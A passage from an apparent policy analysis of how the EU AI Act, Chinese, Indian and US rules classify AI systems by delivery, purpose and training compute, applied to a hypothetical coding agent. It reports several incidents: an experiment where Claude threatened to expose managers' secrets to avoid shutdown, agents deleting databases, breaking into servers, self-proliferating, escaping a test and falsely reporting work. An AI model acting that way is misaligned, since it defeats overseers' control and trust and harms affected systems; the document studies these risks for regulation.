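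A government window that opens thirty days before release may also be late, and it never opens if the company doesn't release the model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before the public could try it in 2023. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which Pistillo cites, put companies' internal models about two months ahead of public ones on average. If that gap is typical, staff will have been using a model for about a month before the window opens.

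### Models that companies keep for themselves

Companies are already using such models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic used one "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release it. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains in the ordinary course of research.

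Safety fears could make this more common. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how widely their colleagues agree. Anthropic did not dispute the basic concern, and its spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

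*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix and colleagues, predicted that companies might also cut back external release to gain a competitive advantage. A company may gain more from using a model to speed up its own research than from selling subscriptions to rivals' engineers.

Internal models can be riskier than the versions customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often give staff "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal agent may also be able to read private code, change production systems or start training runs, none of which a public chatbot can do. A rule that applies only once a system is supplied externally therefore leaves out some of the systems with the fewest safeguards and the most access.

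### Whether the EU Act covers internal deployment

Pistillo argues that the EU Act can still apply to these systems. Its definition of an AI system does not depend on who uses the system, and "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use in the Union. On this reading, an American developer that gives its Dublin engineers an internal coding agent would be putting a system into service. The engineers' employer could also count as a deployer in the EU. Even if the agent runs only in California, the Act could apply when staff in Europe use its output, such as the results of AI research it has done.

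The Act does not mention putting a model into service, so the argument needs an extra step for general-purpose models. Pistillo finds that step in Recital 97, a paragraph of the preamble. Under the recital, a model is treated as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. Staff can do little with a model that has no tools or interface, so most internal models would meet this condition soon after employees began working with them.

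The same text can also be read to exclude models that a company uses only internally. Article 2 applies to general-purpose models when a provider places them on the market, and in ordinary language a company doesn't market a model to itself. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement. Under Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

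The European Commission takes a middle position in its *General FAQ*, which says that the rules for models apply to internal processes that are essential to a product or service supplied to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. An agent that writes code for a company's commercial software would probably be covered, while one that manages its holiday calendar would not. An agent that helps to train the next model is harder to classify, because the product it contributes to may not exist yet and may never go on sale.

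Pistillo's argument is strongest for systems, because the Act's binding text includes the phrase "own use". But an internal coding agent is unlikely to be a high-risk system, so bringing it within the Act would add few duties. The requirements that address loss of control apply to models with systemic risk, and for those models both sides rely on Recital 97. Recitals help courts interpret EU legislation but are not binding. Pistillo calls the question open, and it will probably stay open until the Commission enforces the Act against an internal model or a court rules on one.

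Another weakness of the test about people's rights is that a company decides in advance whether an internal process affects anyone outside. If an agent is supposed to work only on the company's own code, the company may honestly answer no, and that answer becomes wrong only when the agent breaks into someone else's computer.

Legal coverage would not make internal models visible to regulators, either. Kwon and Casper examined the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments through which model providers can show that they comply. Providers owe detailed reports on a model's capabilities and test results when they place it on the market. For internal models, regulators mainly get a "high-level description" of the company's safety processes, plus reports of serious incidents. If a court adopted Pistillo's reading, internal models would count as placed on the market and the detailed reports should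 follow, but the company would still decide when that had happened.

That decision may have no obvious date. Staff might try a model on a few tasks in January, connect it to the company's code in February and depend on it by March. A regulator outside the company would not see any of this, and it can hardly demand documents about a model it doesn't know exists.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill introduced in September 2025, adopts the narrower view by defining "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody. It would have made developers of advanced models hand over code, training data and weights on request, but its ban on deploying without complying would have no effect on a model that stays in the developer's custody. California's law from the same month avoids this problem by placing separate duties on large developers' internal use.

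### Copies without a supplier

Open weights cause the opposite difficulty, because they are released publicly once and nobody controls what happens afterwards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a developer that publishes weights can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Supporters of open models accept much of this but see it as a benefit, since no single company can decide who uses them. Some also suspect that large developers want rules that would entrench their position. They may be right, but that does not change what a regulator can do once the weights are published.

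The EU Act keeps the original developer responsible for a published model with systemic risk. People who modify the model become providers of a new one only in exceptional cases. Someone who runs the model at home for personal purposes has no duties as a deployer. A person who adds tools to the model and gives it to others may become the provider of an AI system, but that status brings few requirements for a general coding agent.

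If an agent self-proliferates by copying itself to a rented server, the copy has no provider or deployer under the Act. The Act defines each as a person, public authority, agency or other body. The agent is none of these, and nobody has supplied the copy or put it into service. The developer may still have duties if it had already placed the model on the market. If the model had never left the company before then and fell outside the Act, no earlier event would have triggered those duties.

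The company renting out the server might be the first outsider able to notice the agent. Yet CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, finds that the Act "barely contemplates" the cloud and model platforms that host large numbers of models, though they could be pivotal for monitoring. Delivery-based rules could extend to these companies, for example by requiring them to report suspicious customers. This would not require identifying who supplied the agent.

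### The case for keeping supply as a trigger

Supply has practical advantages that the other criteria lack. A contract, a download page or an app store listing can prove that a system was supplied. As Kwon and Casper note, external release also brings signals that a company can't easily suppress, including users' complaints, press coverage and independent researchers' tests. European authorities and courts have long experience with the concepts, which the law firm Slaughter and May calls "reasonably well-established in EU law".

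Many harms also begin only when a system is supplied to users. A companion chatbot can't make teenagers dependent on it before they can use it, and a hiring tool can't reject applicants before an employer uses it. China's rules for companion chatbots are a good example of duties that suit a law triggered by supply. Exempting early research is also useful, because requiring full paperwork for every experiment would burden small laboratories and university groups for little gain in safety.

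This defence works for customers, but the three risks can reach people who have never been customers, as Hugging Face and the Australian government discovered. One remedy is to count internal use as another form of delivery. That would include the missing systems but lose much of the appeal of classifying by supply, because a regulator can't look up internal use in an app store. It would need inspections, protected whistleblowers or compulsory registration to know which companies to ask.

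### The test agent at each stage

The test agent's three stages differ only in how the agent is delivered, so comparing them shows what this criterion captures. The table covers a hypothetical developer that is based outside the EU, China and India but has staff in Europe, and that later offers the agent worldwide.

| Rule | Employees only | Online interface | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed; Pistillo's reading would include the system and probably the model | Covers both the system and the model | The developer keeps its duties for the model; people who run it privately have none as deployers |
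| China's 2023 measures | No public service, so no duties | Apply if the public in mainland China can use it | Apply to anyone who builds a public service on it, but not to private use |
| India's intermediary rules | No clear application | Unclear, because the agent generates its own output | Fit a website that hosts the files better than they fit the developer |
| US voluntary framework | No release, so no pre-release access | Government access before launch, if the model qualifies and the developer agrees | No clear new trigger, because the model is already public |

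China's rules for AI companions do not cover a coding tool that doesn't try to imitate a human personality. The device standard would apply only if a manufacturer built the tool into a phone or another consumer product.

The biggest change in the table comes when the company starts selling access, which makes sense because a bad product can now harm customers. The risk of harmful autonomous action changes less, because the agent could already run commands and rent computing power when only employees used it, possibly with fewer restrictions. None of the rules classifies the agent by whether it gives false reports about its work.

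Publishing the weights of a model that is already available online triggers little new regulation in the EU. A company places a model on the market when it *first* makes the model available, which it did by opening the online interface. Read literally, this definition doesn't count the later publication as a new placing on the market. The developer's continuing duty to assess systemic risks should still apply to the decision to publish, but after publication it can't withdraw the model from people who have downloaded it.

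## Classification by purpose and sector

Two employers can buy the same AI agent through the same website, one to rank job applicants and the other to summarise meetings. Only the first use could keep someone from getting a job. Classification by purpose separates the two because the class depends on what the product is for, whereas classification by delivery mode treats them the same.

The EU AI Act uses purpose to define high-risk systems, which face its strictest rules short of a ban. India also regulates AI mainly by application, but leaves the details to each sector's regulators. Both approaches suit a system whose danger lies in the decision it supports. They suit agents less well, because a purpose describes the result someone wants, while the three risks arise from the steps the agent takes to reach it.

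### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first, in Article 6(1), covers an AI system that is a product under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if that product must go through a third-party safety assessment. For example, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical agent that suggests diagnoses from patient data. If the agent's intended purpose meets the legal definition of a medical device, both the medical device rules and the AI Act apply to it.

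The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. An AI system that stops a lift's doors from closing on a passenger has a safety function. A system that only decides which lift to send to which floor does not, though it would still count as a safety component if its failure could endanger someone. This last condition depends on the effects of failure, whatever the provider intended.

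The Omnibus also moved machinery into a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

The second route, in Article 6(2), matters more for agents. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas:

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions |
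| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure |
| Education | Deciding admissions; marking work; detecting cheating |
| Employment | Recruiting staff; managing workers |
| Essential services | Deciding on public benefits; scoring a person's credit; prioritising emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the reliability of evidence; profiling suspects |
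| Migration and borders | Helping to examine asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges; influencing elections |

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it has one of the listed uses, and the list is exhaustive. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) draw fine distinctions between listed and unlisted uses. A border gate that only compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport chip is not covered, but one that also compares the face with a criminal database is, because it performs remote biometric identification. Scoring a person's credit is a listed use, but scoring a company's is not, even when the company's owner backs the loan.

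### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

A provider can still take a system with a listed use out of the high-risk class if the system does one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as filing visa documents in fixed folders;
- improving work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in it;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, without changing any decision unless a person properly reviews it;
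- preparing for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim.

The draft guidelines interpret all four exemptions narrowly. Software that sorts visa documents by type can qualify, but software that marks them "useful" or "less useful" can't, because that is already a judgement on the case. No exemption applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work.

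The provider decides whether an exemption applies. It must write down its reasons before the system goes on sale and register the system in a public EU database. The Omnibus kept this registration requirement but simplified it. Authorities can demand the written assessment, reverse the decision and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

These safeguards cover only providers that acknowledge a listed use and then claim an exemption. If a provider concludes that its product has no listed use, Article 6 does not require it to register. An authority looking for misclassified agents would therefore have to find such providers without the database.

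### How the provider's words decide the purpose

Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. The provider makes the assessment before putting the system on the market or into service, so a CV-screening tool is high-risk on the day it goes on sale, even if it has no customers.

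Purpose is one of the easiest properties to observe, because a regulator can read it in a manual before anyone gets hurt and without access to the developer's computers. But the provider writes the manual, and the system's class depends on it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class just by describing a purpose outside Annex III, or whether authorities may look at how people use the agent. The question matters more for agents than for most software, because a general agent has many possible uses.

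Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, high-risk uses would count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as useful across a wide range of contexts and does not consistently exclude those uses. The system would then be high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer would not be enough if the rest of the provider's material contradicts it. For example, if the terms of service for an office agent forbid its use in recruitment but a video on the company's website shows it ranking applicants, the video would outweigh the terms.

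Under the draft, adding a person who approves each output does not take a system out of the high-risk class, since a recruitment tool is still for recruitment when a manager clicks "confirm". This closes a loophole, because a busy manager may confirm everything. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system does one of the four limited jobs. An agent with no listed purpose, however, stays outside the class even if nobody supervises it.

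The draft also prevents providers from splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. For example, one agent might collect job applications, a second score them and a third write the rejection letters. The collecting agent might qualify for an exemption if it worked alone, but it loses that exemption if the three linked agents together serve a high-risk purpose, because they then count as a single system. The test is again the shared purpose, so linking a thousand coding agents that exchange notes and break into a website would not make them high-risk if no listed use connects them.

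The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The consultation on it closed on 23 July 2026, according to the law firm Arendt. The compliance company Secure Privacy says the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have been published by early December. Secure Privacy still expects authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it should keep a written record of its reasons.

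### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

None of the requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. The Omnibus postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

The main reason was that the technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply, were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others are still in development. Delays in setting up national authorities also contributed.

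Some systems will have longer to comply. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This arrangement suits a scanner that stays the same for years, but its effect on an agent will depend largely on whether authorities treat a new underlying model or a new set of tools as a significant design change.

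### Unlisted tasks can still go badly wrong

Classifying systems by purpose works well for many of the harms that worried the Act's drafters. Nannini and colleagues observe that the same basic design, a language model that can call tools, may screen CVs in one company and summarise meeting notes in another. The first use triggers all the high-risk requirements, while the second triggers only transparency duties. This difference makes sense if the concern is unfair rejection, which the note-summarising agent cannot cause however badly it performs.

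Their survey of nine common types of agent also shows a gap in the criterion. Recruitment and clinical agents are high-risk, and an agent that manages computer systems is high-risk if those systems are critical infrastructure. The survey describes no way for a coding agent to be classed as high-risk. It lists only transparency duties and the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, which applies if the agent's code goes into such products. Yet the same entry notes that a draft EU cybersecurity standard identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. That standard is meant to support the requirements for high-risk systems, so a coding agent outside the class would have no duty to meet those requirements.

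The incidents of the past year fit this pattern. The agents were researching medical spending in the Medicare case, taking a hacking test in the Hugging Face case and maintaining software in the Kiro case. Even if a provider had described these tasks honestly, none would have resembled a use listed in Annex III.

Coverage is most arguable for Kiro, because Annex III includes safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure. Under the Omnibus definition, a component can qualify if its failure endangers people or property, so an agent that controls a large cloud service might be covered. But Kiro's outage interrupted a tool for tracking spending, which is far from endangering anyone.

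### Means that no provider declared

An agent's purpose does not determine how the agent will pursue it. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude access to a fictional company's emails and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. In the emails, the agent found personal information and learned that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal the information unless the managers cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic built the situation to see whether something like this could happen, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would happen in an office. But a regulator who read only the stated goal would have had no warning of the blackmail.

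Self-proliferation is even further from any declared purpose. No ordinary provider will write in a manual that its agent copies itself to other people's servers. Disclosing this would not make the agent high-risk anyway, because Annex III does not list such a use, so better disclosure of purposes would not help. The agent might start copying itself while doing recruitment, which is listed, or software testing, which is not, and the copies would be equally hard to shut down in both cases.

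Deceptive behaviour is slightly more likely to be covered, under Article 5 of the Act. This article bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, whether or not the system is high-risk. Nannini and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office considers the ban "particularly relevant" for agents. It could cover an agent that tricks customers out of their savings, but an agent that falsely reports having run a software test would rarely meet all the conditions, even if an engineer relies on the report and releases faulty code.

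### What foreseeable misuse adds

One reply to these criticisms is that the EU AI Act already requires providers to consider uses beyond the intended purpose. Under Article 9, they must assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Nannini and colleagues advise companies that sell general agent platforms either to restrict the platform's purpose, by contract and by technical means, or to design for the strictest class that they can foresee their customers' uses falling into.

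This is prudent advice, but the legal duty is narrower. Article 9 is a requirement for high-risk systems, so it applies only after a system has been classified as high-risk. The draft guidelines keep misuse separate from intended purpose and consider foreseeable uses mainly when the provider has described the product broadly. Those uses must also be listed in Annex III. It is now quite foreseeable that a coding agent may delete a database, but this does not make the agent any more likely to fall under an Annex III entry.

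"Misuse" is also an awkward word for an agent's own choice. The engineer whose agent deleted the only backup had used the product as intended. The words about interaction with other systems might cover an agent that gets into someone else's server, but they apply less clearly to an agent that makes a bad choice on the machine where it was supposed to work.

### Whether the Commission could add coding agents

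The Commission must review Annex III every year and can amend it without the full legislative process, so defenders of the Act can fairly say that the list was never meant to be final. If agents keep breaking into computers, the Commission could add the relevant uses.

Under Article 7(1), the Commission can add a new use only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and carries a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It could probably add more uses within critical infrastructure, such as agents that administer hospital networks or cloud services. A general entry for coding agents would be much harder to justify, because software development is not one of the eight areas. Adding a ninth area would take new legislation.

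Even then, someone would have to decide which purpose the entry should describe. "Software development" would cover a great many harmless products, such as code completion tools, but not the agent that was researching medical spending. A purpose broad enough to cover every recent incident would be nearly as broad as "using a computer".

The Omnibus offers a more promising model. It bans AI systems made to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's regulation, the ban also covers systems for which such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent them. It can therefore apply to an image generator sold for advertising.

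Lawmakers could write a similar rule for agents that gain unauthorised access to computers, which would make the provider's description of the product matter much less, but the rule would be harder to apply. A regulator can test an image generator by entering the same prompt several times. An agent may break into a server only once in many thousands of runs, when something blocks its task, so it would be difficult to prove that the outcome is reproducible.

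### Would high-risk status help?

Classifying agents as high-risk helps only if the requirements for that class address the three risks. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the requirements fit agents. They analyse agents that are already high-risk and find that Article 15, which requires accuracy, consistency and robustness, suits systems whose answers can be checked. A credit-scoring model's predictions can be compared with what borrowers later did, but an agent that allocates scarce housing has to balance several aims, and there may be no single correct allocation to compare its decision with.

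Their example is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine in the company's office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and handled stock competently, but it repeatedly sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to employees who talked it into them. An average accuracy score would have hidden these failures, because Claude did most of the job well and particular parts very badly.

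The criticism is persuasive about the accuracy requirement, but other high-risk requirements look more useful. Logs let an investigator compare what an agent did with what it reported, which is the most direct check on false reports. Human oversight under Article 14 could have given a person the chance to stop Kiro's deletion. Nannini and colleagues argue that the cybersecurity requirement should lead providers to limit an agent's access rights outside the model, so that the limits hold even if the model tries to exceed them. For example, an email agent that only sorts messages would have no right to send or delete them.

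They also propose doing some of the classification just before an agent acts. Software around the agent would match each proposed action to a type of decision, such as approving a refund, and to the business process it belongs to. The action would inherit that process's legal and risk labels. The software would combine these labels with live information, including the model's confidence, to determine whether a person must approve the action, so two refunds could receive different oversight.

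This partly solves the problem of undeclared means, since it covers the step as well as the purpose. But it depends on every action passing through the checkpoint, and a system of labels for refunds and emails would not have had a label for the way OpenAI's agents escaped from their test. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace.

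### India's sector regulators

India's AI Governance Guidelines leave most applications to existing laws and sector regulators instead of setting out a list like Annex III. The central bank would deal with AI in lending, for example, and the securities regulator with AI in trading. This has an advantage over the EU's reliance on the supplier's documents, because a banking regulator can hold a bank responsible for what its software does, whatever purpose the supplier wrote in the manual.

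The guidelines name six categories of risk: malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control, and threats to national security. Loss of control comes closer to covering harmful autonomous action and self-proliferation than anything in Annex III does. But these categories of harm do not sort products into classes or attach duties to them, so a provider cannot tell from the list which of its products need testing.

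To fill this gap, the guidelines recommend a framework for assessing and classifying risk that suits Indian conditions and is based on evidence of actual harm. Neither the guidelines nor the February 2026 amendment to the rules for intermediaries provides that framework. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable for bias in lending, where a regulator can study thousands of past decisions, but less reasonable for self-proliferation, because the first well-documented case might be irreversible.

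Loss of control also does not naturally fall to any one sector regulator. The central bank can act if a bank's agent moves money without permission, but if a software company's agent breaks into a foreign website during a test, there may be no sector regulator to supervise the company's AI. The Medicare breach would have posed the same problem. A health regulator can set rules for hospitals and insurers, but the agent belonged to an AI developer that was only looking for data.

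### The test agent, with and without an exclusion clause

The test agent writes software, which is not a listed use. It can also write and run a script to sort job applications if asked, so its class in the EU depends heavily on how its developer describes it. The table applies the Commission's draft to four versions of the agent's sales and technical material, assuming the agent is on sale through its online interface.

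| How the developer describes the agent | Likely EU class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "For anything you can do on a computer", with no exclusions | High-risk | The broad description takes in listed uses |
| For software development, with no mention of other uses | Probably not high-risk, but open to dispute | The stated purpose is unlisted, though listed uses are feasible |
| For software development, with a clause in every document excluding high-risk uses | Not high-risk | The limits are clear and consistent |
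| An exclusion in the terms of service, but advertisements showing the agent ranking job applicants | High-risk | The advertisements promote a listed use |

The agent has the same model, tools and access in every row. From December 2027, a developer that markets the agent broadly without the clause would have to keep logs, provide for human oversight and manage risks. Those duties would reduce the danger of a deleted database, but they would apply because the agent might rank job applicants. Adding the clause would let the developer drop them, even though the clause does nothing to reduce the danger to the database.

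A consistent clause also shifts responsibility. If a customer turns the agent into a recruitment tool, the customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Omnibus requires the original developer to help by sharing technical documents and known failures and giving access for testing. The developer escapes this duty if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The customer would still have to make the agent comply, but would get much less help from the company that understands it best.

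When only employees use the agent on the company's own software, its purpose is not on the Act's high-risk list, so the agent would not be high-risk even if the Act covers internal use. Once the company publishes the weights, Article 6 does not apply to them, because it classifies AI systems and a model alone is not one. The developer still has separate EU duties for general-purpose models. Anyone who adds tools to the model and supplies the result to others declares a new purpose, so one supplier may offer it as a coding assistant and another may sell it for screening tenants.

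## Classification by training compute

The EU, California, New York and South Korea all use training compute to identify the models that need the most scrutiny. Their laws compare the number of operations used to train a model with a fixed threshold, so the model's class does not depend on who uses it or how its provider describes it.

### Estimating the number of operations

For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

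C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict a token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

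The test agent's model has 300 billion active parameters, and its developer trained it on 22 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2.2 × 10^13) = 3.96 × 10^25 FLOP

"Active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model has two trillion parameters in total, someone who mistakenly put that number into the formula would get 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP and conclude that the model exceeds California's threshold.

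The developer's hardware provides a second estimate. Suppose the developer used 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second but in practice run at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, training takes about ten million seconds, or 116 days. An auditor with access to the company's records could check whether the two estimates agree. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers of general-purpose models may use either method, with a margin of error of 30%.

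The formula covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. The EU and California include this later training in the total, so it can keep rising for months after pretraining ends.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

| Threshold | Where | What it means | Main duties |
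|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU, Commission guidelines | The model is probably general-purpose, if it can generate text, speech, images or video | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | The law presumes that the model has systemic risk | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft |
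| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | The model is a "frontier model" | Publish a report before release, with further duties for developers with high revenue |
| 10^26 | New York's RAISE Act | The model is a "frontier model" | Similar to California's |
| 10^26 | South Korea's AI Basic Act | The system may need safety measures | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and prepare for incidents |

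Exceeding the lower EU threshold suggests, but does not establish, that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it only transcribes speech. Exceeding the Korean threshold isn't decisive either, because a system meets the criteria in the government's decree only if it also uses the most advanced technology and poses a serious risk to life, safety or basic rights.

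California's law inspired New York's RAISE Act, among other frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the RAISE Act's training-compute threshold as 10^26 operations. The version that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Distillation can transfer much of the large model's ability for a fraction of its training compute, so a threshold based only on the small model's own training will miss that ability.

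Of the four, only the EU has a law that provides a formal way to contest the result. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the class. A model that was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP to generate video, and can barely write code or use tools, could plausibly qualify for the exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, which the next section covers.

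The EU has a separate test for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For the test agent's model, the threshold would be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Some of these thresholds are much easier to update than others. The Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold without new legislation, and the Korean government can change its decree. California's legislature made its threshold harder to change. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation and excluded all foundation models below the compute threshold.

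### Why lawmakers use compute

A developer must plan its training compute before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. The law can therefore require precautions, such as protecting the parameters from theft, before a dangerous model exists.

Compute is also relatively easy to count. Two regulators with the same records should reach nearly the same figure, even if they disagree about which tests best measure a model's ability to hack. A model also cannot lower its training compute by behaving deceptively in a test.

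Finally, a high threshold spares most small developers. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for a chip like those in the example above, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million. A university group that adapts an existing model for a few thousand dollars stays far below both amounts.

These advantages would justify a fixed threshold if the relationship between compute and ability were stable, but developers have been changing it in several ways.

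### The same ability for less compute

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability needs C₀ operations today, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / 6^t

A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. The required compute would fall from California's threshold (10^26) to the EU's (10^25) in about fifteen months. In about nine months, a competitor could match the test agent's model, which was trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, without exceeding 10^25.

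The calculation assumes that improvements work equally well at every scale, but many don't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some algorithms help a lot in large training runs but little or not at all in small ones. The sixfold rate is therefore a better guide to the next year or two than to how soon a frontier capability will need only 10^23 FLOP. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, though, the compute needed for a capability would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in about two years, which is a short time for legislation.

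Lowering the threshold every year would bring in too many ordinary models, because more of them exceed any given threshold as chips get cheaper and companies build bigger clusters. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Over time, a fixed threshold can therefore miss some dangerous models while covering many unremarkable ones.

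Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would cover 14 to 16 new models each year, so the regulator's workload would barely grow. But whether a developer's model was covered would depend on a rival's secret training run. The threshold would also drop older models just because somebody trained a bigger one, even though the older models would be no safer.

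### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has weakened the link between a model's size and its ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its AI capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. At roughly the same time, the leading developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

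Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show the effect in particular models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, so lower is better. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

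GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than either model but still scored well below o3.

The numbers became public because of a disagreement over how to slow AI development. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. For example, a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

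机器之心's account of Kaplan's article covers two more objections. A developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how it adjusts the learning rate late in training, because customers don't pay for low loss. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller models, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

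Legal compute thresholds avoid part of this problem because they include reinforcement learning in the total. A company can't escape California's law just by moving operations from one stage of training to another. But every operation counts equally toward the total, even though one spent on reinforcement learning may add much more ability than one spent on pretraining. Two models with the same total can therefore differ greatly in ability.

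### Inference compute

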